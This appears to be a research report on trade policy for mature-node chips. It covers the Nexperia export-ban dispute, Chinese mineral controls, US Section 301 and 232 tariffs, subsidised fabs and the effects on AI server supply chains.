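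Nexperia had about 5% of the world market for simple car chips by revenue, but a much higher share by number of chips. Infineon, Onsemi and others sell equivalent parts. But a carmaker has to test a new supplier's part before using it in an airbag or engine controller, and a single car often contains hundreds of Nexperia's parts. The European carmakers' association said that approving new suppliers and building up their production would take "several months", while stocks would last "only a few weeks", according to European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*.

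The export ban stalled European car production lines for several weeks, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Volkswagen found another supplier that could make up for the lost supply, Autofile reports, while the parts maker Bosch warned that it might have to adjust production at some plants.

Honda published the clearest figures. According to WardsAuto, its finance chief said the shortage would reduce the year's North American shipments by 110,000 vehicles, or about 3% of the company's worldwide total. Adnkronos' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025) puts the cost at 150 billion yen. If all of that came from the North American vehicles, Honda lost about 1.4 million yen (roughly $9,000) per vehicle, whereas 300 parts at two cents apiece would have cost $6.

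### A truce between governments and a divided company

President Trump and President Xi agreed to a trade truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. In early November China began to allow exports from Dongguan again, though Nexperia noted that China was doing so through exemptions and had not fully restored the supply chain. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the suspension as a constructive step in return for Chinese goodwill. Wingtech did not regain control because the court's measures stayed in place.

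By then the company had split. Nexperia's headquarters announced on 29 October that it had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan because the Chinese arm refused to pay for them, according to Nexperia's second *Update on company developments* (2025). Lifting the export ban could not repair this split, which left the Chinese arm with the packaging plant but no European wafers, and the headquarters with wafers but without most of its packaging.

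Each half of Nexperia has since tried to replace the other. *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions* (Jacobs) reports that the headquarters planned a $300 million expansion in Malaysia and wanted 90% of production to come from outside China by mid-2026. In May, Nexperia's *Company message* (2026) said that many products were available as usual and that the company expected the rest to return to normal during the year.

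Nexperia's Chinese arm turned to domestic 12-inch wafers. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reports the arm's announcement that it had complete supply chains in China for power switches and logic chips. The announcement slightly overstates its progress. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), the arm had only reached early trial production in July and August, and in September its head still expected that supplying all three main product lines from within China would take until the end of the year.

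The ownership dispute is now in Dutch and Chinese courts. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation of Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, and by August the court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia has sued Wingtech in Amsterdam for $2 billion, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

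On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims from the Chinese court or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). The court-appointed managers may look for new investors, but Nexperia said on 12 November that nobody had decided to reduce Wingtech's stake (24-ore, *Wingtech do të apelojë vendimin e gjykatës holandeze për Nexperia-n*).

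### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China's controls on minerals affect far more companies than the Nexperia ban did. In December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States. It also banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium. Manufacturers use gallium in efficient power switches and lasers, and germanium in optical fibre.

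In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and electronics. On 9 October it announced much broader rules. O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025) lists them, including two announcements that applied to foreign companies outside China.

The Commerce Ministry's Announcement 61 resembled the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would have needed the ministry's permission to ship certain products between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. For example, a Japanese magnet maker could have needed a Chinese licence to supply a Dutch lithography company. The ministry would have decided case by case on exports used to make logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the tools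 and materials for either. It would have done the same for exports used in AI research with potential military uses.

Beijing suspended the October rules on 7 November 2025, before most of the requirements for foreign-made products were due to start. The United States suspended the affiliates rule at the same time. Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and each government renewed its own for only two months.

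| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| China's licensing of seven rare earths | In force |

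Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has suspended the affiliates rule without changing it, so the rule will return automatically unless the agency acts again. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports a matching extension of China's own suspension. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that exporters still need ordinary Chinese licences for minerals covered by China's suspended ban on exports to the US.

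If the affiliates rule returns in January, it will probably cover Nexperia, because the rule is based on ownership and the Dutch court took away only Wingtech's control. Selling more than half of the company to unlisted investors would take Nexperia outside the rule, but Wingtech is fighting in two countries to regain control of it.

### Penalties for obeying foreign sanctions

China has also made it riskier for companies to comply with other countries' controls. In 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to follow foreign sanctions, according to IO+. If the MATCH Act passed and Washington refused to let ASML service machines at SMIC, ASML could have to choose between violating US law by honouring its service contract and violating Chinese rules by breaking it.

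Wingtech's lawsuit suggests how such penalties might work, although it relies on an older statute, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) reports that Wingtech called the Dutch order and court rulings discriminatory measures against a Chinese company. The Dongguan court could act quickly because Nexperia had cash and subsidiaries in China. Such penalties are less of a threat to a company with no assets there than to ASML, which has a great deal to lose.

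### Comparing the two sides' leverage

| Measure | Time until it does harm | Time to find substitutes | Cost to the side using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's ban on Nexperia's parts | Weeks | Months | Lost business for Chinese plants, and buyers who look elsewhere |
| China's controls on gallium and rare earths | Weeks to months, depending on stocks | Probably years | Small export losses, and more mining and refining abroad |
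| US controls on AI processors and their memory | Up to two years, because buyers stockpiled | Years | Lost sales for Nvidia and memory makers |
| US and allied controls on chipmaking tools | Over a year for new production lines | Years, longest for lithography | Lost sales for toolmakers in one of their largest markets |

China's measures work faster than American controls, which makes them useful in a negotiation that lasts a few weeks. The ban on Nexperia's exports lasted about a month, which was longer than some carmakers' chip inventories lasted but too short for most carmakers to approve new parts. American controls do more lasting damage, because another supplier of diodes is far easier to find than another supplier of EUV machines. Gallium and rare earths are China's strongest leverage because a shortage would begin quickly and be slow to fix.

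Using mature-node chips as leverage also weakens that leverage. Nexperia's headquarters began moving production out of China within weeks, and the Chinese arm went almost a year without European wafers. People in the industry told Yicai Global that rival chipmakers had probably taken some of its market.

### Could China cut off parts for AI servers?

Counting chips by the foundry that made them can understate the risk to AI hardware. A power switch made in a German fab may still depend on a Chinese packaging plant, as Nexperia's did. A server maker therefore needs to know where its suppliers package their parts as well as where they make the wafers.

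Even so, AI companies would be harder to pressure than carmakers. SMIC estimates that there are about 220 power-related chips per processor. For the 5.9 million processors that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, that comes to 1.3 billion parts, just over 1% of the number Nexperia alone ships in a year, although many of them are of different types. If the parts cost $1 each on average, AI companies could easily afford a year's reserve, which would cost $220 per processor, less than 1% of the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumed for a B300.

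The risk has grown since 2025 because there is less spare capacity. In November 2026 Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the company was "totally oversubscribed" and that some competitors had moved capacity away from the kind of product it makes, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). He said AI data centres were absorbing capacity and the car industry was suffering badly. If China imposed a new export ban, fewer rivals would have room to fill the gap, and carmakers would again be the first affected.

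A ban aimed at AI servers could still delay some of them by weeks or months if it covered a part that few companies make, such as certain switches for 48-volt supplies, but it is unlikely to reduce the world's supply of AI compute for long. Mature-node chips give China more influence through the car industry than through AI servers, because a government might relax controls on something else to limit carmakers' losses.

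### Has fear of retaliation softened US controls?

The affiliates rule is the clearest case. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says Washington agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China's suspension of its rare-earth restrictions. This is strong evidence that minerals give China leverage, but only weak evidence that cheap chips do. American car plants needed Nexperia's exports, which resumed under the same truce, but the only concession known to have been exchanged for the rule's suspension was on rare earths.

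The Dutch decision is better evidence about chips, because the government cited China's steps to restore supplies when it suspended its order. However, Karremans also said he no longer feared that Nexperia would move its headquarters. Beijing got at most a partial result, since Wingtech remained shut out.

There is little sign that fear of losing mature-node chips has changed US policy on AI processors. Trump approved H200 sales about six weeks after the truce, but his administration justified the sales as a way to strengthen American technology. BIS announced its restrictions on rented computing days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, yet on 24 November it extended the pause on its gallium and germanium ban. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global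 supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes similar Chinese protests in July against the chip bills in Congress, which have since moved closer to becoming law.

The suspension of the affiliates rule has probably added little to China's AI compute. While it lasts, unlisted subsidiaries of companies such as Huawei can buy some American goods more easily. But exporting Nvidia's best processors or the most advanced chipmaking tools to China requires a licence whoever the buyer is.

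## Tariffs and subsidies for mature-node chips outside China

The United States places tariffs on imports of Chinese chips. It also subsidises mature-node fabs at home, as do the European Union, Japan and India. Both policies are meant to sustain production outside China, but the tariffs apply to few of the Chinese chips that Americans use.

### The Section 301 investigation

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) impose tariffs on a country whose practices are unreasonable and burden American commerce. USTR opened an investigation of Chinese legacy chips in December 2024, under the Biden administration. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors*, the investigation covered chips sold on their own and chips inside cars, medical devices and other products.

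USTR found that Chinese authorities had issued more than 100 plans for the chip industry over 25 years, with about 170 numerical targets. The last published market-share targets were 80% of sales in China and 56% abroad. USTR reasons that Chinese companies can reach such shares only by displacing foreign ones, and that subsidies, import barriers and forced technology transfer help them do so. It also cites China's restrictions on gallium and germanium as evidence that Beijing will exploit other countries' dependence.

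The plans are good evidence of what Beijing wants. The evidence of harm is weaker, because USTR's notice says American companies lost sales and invested too little but gives no figures for either.

On 23 December 2025 USTR ruled against China and set a new tariff of 0% for 18 months. The rate will rise on 23 June 2027 to a level that USTR must announce at least 30 days earlier. The new tariff adds to an older Section 301 tariff, which covers the same 18 customs categories, began at 25% in August 2018 and rose to 50% in January 2025. Mondaq's *Blank Slate Or Bargaining Chip?* notes that the zero rate avoided disrupting the trade truce and let President Trump choose a rate later. Beijing still objected, according to TRT World's *US delays China chip tariffs until 2027 despite 'unfair' practices*.

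The US government has since introduced other Section 301 tariffs, including a new set in July 2026, after an earlier group of tariffs lost its legal basis. TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026) reported that a separate investigation into overcapacity might extend to chips, though Taiwanese analysts expected little effect on advanced nodes. In late November the US government proposed raising duties on 14 economies, including China, by 15% to 20%, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). If those duties cover chips, the rate on Chinese chips could rise before June 2027.

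### How the Section 232 tariff differs

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security, whichever country they come from. In January 2026 President Trump used it to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes these as chips not intended for use in the United States. They include H200s bound for China. National Law Review lists several exemptions, including chips for American data centres, start-ups and research.

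The two tariffs use different customs codes and do not overlap (Cassidy Levy Kent, *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*).

| Import | Section 301 chip tariff | Section 232 chip tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 for an American data centre | None | Exempt |
| Nvidia H200 passing through to China | None | 25% |
| Chinese power chip imported on its own | 50% | None |
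| The same power chip inside a washing machine | None | None |

The administration has also considered a second phase with broader chip tariffs and relief for companies that manufacture in the United States, according to VATupdate (2026). On 22 May 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said no such tariff was imminent. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미 무역대표, 전면적 반도체 관세 “적절한 시점에 부과”* (2026) reports that he wanted to let companies building American fabs import a certain number of chips. A broad tariff without generous exemptions would affect AI far more than the existing tariffs do, because American data centres get most of their processors from Taiwan.

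### Why a tariff on bare chips misses its target

The 18 customs categories cover silicon, wafers, chips and parts of chips, but not finished products. Manufacturers assemble most of the world's electronics in Asia, so Chinese chips usually reach American buyers inside other products.

The Bureau of Industry and Security survey suggests that a tariff on the chips themselves could raise little money. The 97 manufacturers surveyed had revenue of nearly $3 trillion and used about $111 billion worth of chips. Chinese-owned foundries made 1.3% of those chips by value, or about $1.4 billion. A 50% tariff on all of them would have cost about $720 million, or 0.02% of the manufacturers' revenue. The survey is a limited guide to imports because three large companies accounted for 80% of the Chinese-made chips, and foreign brands' products may contain more of them.

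Suppose a $400 washing machine contains a $2 controller chip made in China. A company that assembles the machine in Ohio imports the chip separately and pays a $1 tariff on it. A competitor that assembles the same machine in Thailand and ships it to the United States pays only the duty on washing machines, which is the same with or without a Chinese chip. The tariff therefore gives the Ohio company a small reason to move assembly abroad and gives the competitor no reason to change chip suppliers. Doubling the rate in June 2027 would raise the Ohio company's tariff to $2 without changing the competitor's incentive.

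A component tariff, which would tax the Chinese chips inside imported goods, could solve this problem. It would add $1 to the cost of the Thai machine, or 0.25%. BIS found that, among wafers for which suppliers had comparable prices, the median price was 10% lower at Chinese-owned foundries. If the price gap were the same for finished chips, an equivalent from elsewhere would cost $2.22, so under the tariff the Thai factory would save 78 cents per machine by switching. If testing the new chip cost $200,000, the switch would pay for itself after about 256,000 machines. Makers of popular models would switch, and makers of niche ones would probably pay the tariff.

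Enforcing a component tariff would be much harder than calculating it, because many manufacturers do not know which foundry made their chips and nothing on a chip normally shows it. Among defence-related products known or expected to contain Chinese-made chips, manufacturers could name the foundry for only 23%. American or European companies designed almost all the Chinese-made chips in the survey, so the brand does not identify the foundry either.

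A different US law does cover finished goods. From December 2027, it bars federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from certain Chinese companies. Government purchases made up only 10% of sales in the survey, but 72% of the products had some government use. A manufacturer is unlikely to design a separate version for one small customer, so the ban could remove these chips from products sold to everyone. The ban has the same tracing problem as a component tariff, but the risk of losing government contracts gives manufacturers a stronger reason to comply than a $1 duty does.

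### Four subsidised fabs

Governments outside China have put more money into new fabs than their tariffs on chips are likely to raise. The table lists one project from each of four programmes.

| Fab | Process | Public money | Planned capacity | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments, Sherman, United States | 45–130 nm | Up to $1.6 billion in grants, shared by three fabs, plus a 35% tax credit | Tens of millions of chips a day at the first fab | December 2025 |
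| ESMC, Dresden, Germany | 12–28 nm | €5 billion | 40,000 12-inch wafers a month | Planned for late 2027 |
| JASM, Kumamoto, Japan | 12–28 nm | Up to ¥476 billion | 55,000 12-inch wafers a month | Late 2024 |
| Tata Electronics, Dholera, India | 28–110 nm | Half the project's cost from the central government, plus state aid | 50,000 12-inch wafers a month | Originally planned for December 2026 |

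TSMC leads the ventures in Dresden, Germany, and Kumamoto, Japan, and Taiwan's Powerchip supplies the technology for the one in Dholera, India. At the exchange rates when the subsidies were approved, Kumamoto received about $3.5 billion, Dresden $5.5 billion, and Dholera $5.5 billion from India's central government alone. That is roughly $64,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity in Kumamoto, $138,000 in Dresden and $110,000 in Dholera.

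Together these three fabs would add 145,000 wafers a month at full output. SMIC alone added about 49,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2025, measured in the same wafer size, so the three fabs equal about three years of its growth at that rate. They can give carmakers a second source of chips, but they cannot match China's expansion.

American support goes beyond the $1.6 billion in grants. Texas Instruments' *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that the company had received $630 million of its grant by mid-2026. Including tax credits, it received $2.4 billion under the CHIPS Act in the two years to June 2026, or 29% of the $8.2 billion it spent on plant and equipment. SMIC's grants and new capital from minority shareholders came to about 30% of its capital spending in 2025. The comparison is rough, because SMIC's figure includes equity investment and leaves out tax relief, but it weakens any claim that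 only China subsidises chipmaking on this scale.

### China's case against American analogue chips

China has accused American chipmakers of much the same conduct. On 13 September 2025 its Commerce Ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation, which examines whether foreign companies are selling below their home price or cost and harming local producers. A provincial chip association had requested it, according to CGTN's *China launches anti-dumping probe on certain U.S. analog IC chips* (2025). The case covered interface chips, which carry signals between devices, and gate drivers, which control power switches, both made at 40 nm or above.

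Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Broadcom and Onsemi were the main targets of China's dumping probe into analog chips. Together they hold 41% of the Chinese market, according to *China's semiconductor strategy* (Catarata, 2025). The applicants submitted evidence that imports of the chips rose 37% between 2022 and 2024 while prices fell 52%, the newsletter Geopolitechs reports. They alleged a dumping margin of over 300%, according to TrendForce's *China Opens Analog Chip Dumping Probe Against TI, Broadcom and Others* (2025). At that margin, the fair price would be more than four times the price charged in China.

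The price comparison is weak because it starts in 2022, when the pandemic shortage had raised chip prices, so some of the fall would have happened without dumping. SMIC's prices also fell after 2023, and US officials would not accept that as proof that American companies were dumping.

The timing suggests that China opened the case to gain leverage in trade talks. Fortune's *China starts probes targeting US semiconductor sector* (2025) reports that China opened it just before the talks, alongside a second investigation into US chip restrictions. The explanation published by China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) began with complaints about US export controls. The potential gain for Chinese companies was also modest. Yicai Global's *China Probe on US Analog Chips Could Unlock USD350 Million Market* put it at 2.5 billion yuan, or 1.3% of a Chinese analogue market worth about 195 billion yuan.

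China seems to have let the case lapse under the truce. In November 2025 the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would end its investigations of American chip companies, including anti-dumping investigations. The ministry nevertheless kept its consultation open until 28 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce closes consultation on anti-dumping investigation*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *China Initiates Antidumping Duty Investigation into Analog Chips* gave 13 September 2026 as the estimated date for a final ruling. That date passed with no publicly known ruling, extension or formal termination.

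China pursued a similar case against Japan, with which it had no truce. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of dichlorosilane, a chemical used in chipmaking, and by September it was demanding deposits of up to 99.2% from importers, according to The Straits Times' *China hits Japan with anti-dumping measures on chip chemical*. The American and Chinese chip cases, by contrast, ended for now without a new duty, though each government can revive its threat.

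### Can fabs outside China survive?

The effect of a 10% price gap depends on how full a fab is. A fab that can process 1 million wafers a year might have fixed costs of $400 million, including $300 million of depreciation, and spend another $400 on each wafer. At a price of $1,000, each wafer contributes $600 towards the fixed costs, so the fab breaks even at 667,000 wafers, or 67% of capacity.

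| Situation | Price per wafer | Utilisation needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Normal price, no subsidy | $1,000 | 67% |
| Price matches a 10% cheaper rival, no subsidy | $900 | 80% |
| Same price, government pays half the cost of buildings and machines | $900 | 50% |
| Shortage raises prices by 10%, no subsidy | $1,100 | 57% |

With these illustrative costs, the unsubsidised fab would lose money if it matched the lower price in a slump like that of early 2023, when SMIC was running at 68% of capacity. If subsidies paid half its capital costs, it would make a profit. In a shortage, it would do well without subsidies.

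Some American suppliers told BIS in 2024 that they were already facing very low prices from subsidised Chinese rivals. One supplier expected overcapacity in the second half of the decade. Several had looked for foundries outside China to take over their Chinese orders but found none willing, partly because the work paid too little.

The 2026 boom has changed that, at least temporarily. Texas Instruments' revenue rose 21% in the first half of the year, and its sales to companies based in China rose 24%, so Chinese rivals had not yet driven it out of their home market. Its prices were flat in that period, according to Statementdog's *德州儀器 (TXN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), so the gain came from selling more chips. Price increases began to take effect in the third quarter, and East Money's *今年第三轮！模拟芯片大厂涨价* (2026) reports that the company announced its third round on 1 September. Gross margin reached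 64.2% that quarter, according to DoNews (2026).

Most of its competitors also grew. 中财网's *模拟半导体Q2业绩强劲 德州仪器营收增22.8%* (2026) lists second-quarter growth of 48% at Monolithic Power Systems and 38% at Microchip, though Skyworks' sales fell 3%.

Texas Instruments would probably have survived without the shortage. Its operating margin was already 35% in the second quarter of 2025, and it says a chip costs about 40% less to make on a 12-inch wafer than on an 8-inch one. That saving is much larger than the typical discount at a Chinese foundry. Customers also cannot simply order its designs from SMIC. A foundry such as UMC competes with Chinese fabs more directly and has less room to cut prices.

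The new foundries will find it hardest to compete after 2028. The Dresden plant is due to reach full output in 2029, after SMIC expects the shortage to end, and will then compete with Chinese foundries that have expanded for several more years. It has some protection because Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10% and plan to buy its chips. Sony, Denso and Toyota own stakes in the Kumamoto plant. Foundries without committed customers will probably need further subsidies in the next slump, or rules like the US procurement ban that give buyers a reason to pay more.

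A higher tariff in June 2027 would be badly timed for American buyers because it would come during the shortage that SMIC forecasts. It would raise the cost of chips that suppliers can get only from Chinese-owned foundries, without moving their production.

### Does the money compete with AI chips?

In the United States and Japan, advanced fabs have received far more public money than mature ones. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and reserved $2 billion of it for mature nodes. TSMC was awarded $6.6 billion for advanced fabs in Arizona, about four times Texas Instruments' award. These grants come from a fixed budget, while the tax credit has no overall limit. Japan has committed over ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, which is developing 2 nm chips, more than three times Kumamoto's subsidy.

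Europe's record also gives little sign that mature fabs crowd out advanced ones. Germany offered Intel about €10 billion for an advanced fab in Magdeburg, twice what the mature-node fab in Dresden received, and Intel cancelled the project in 2025 for commercial reasons. India chose to start with mature nodes because it had no large commercial fab to build an advanced industry on.

The subsidies are also small compared with spending on AI hardware. At the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumed for a B300, the Texas Instruments grant would buy 40,000 processors, less than 1% of Nvidia's expected output in 2026. Competition for skilled workers and equipment is more plausible than competition for money, especially for immersion lithography machines while ASML is short of capacity.

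Mature-node subsidies can also help AI directly. Texas Instruments' data-centre revenue rose about 90% from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Texas Instruments Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Texas Instruments' managers expect 800-volt power systems to require more conversion stages, and therefore more of its chips. At mid-year, the company held 196 days of inventory and had finished cleanrooms ready for machines. It can therefore expand faster than a company that still has to build a fab, so its subsidised fabs are one of the quicker ways to relieve a shortage of power chips for AI servers.
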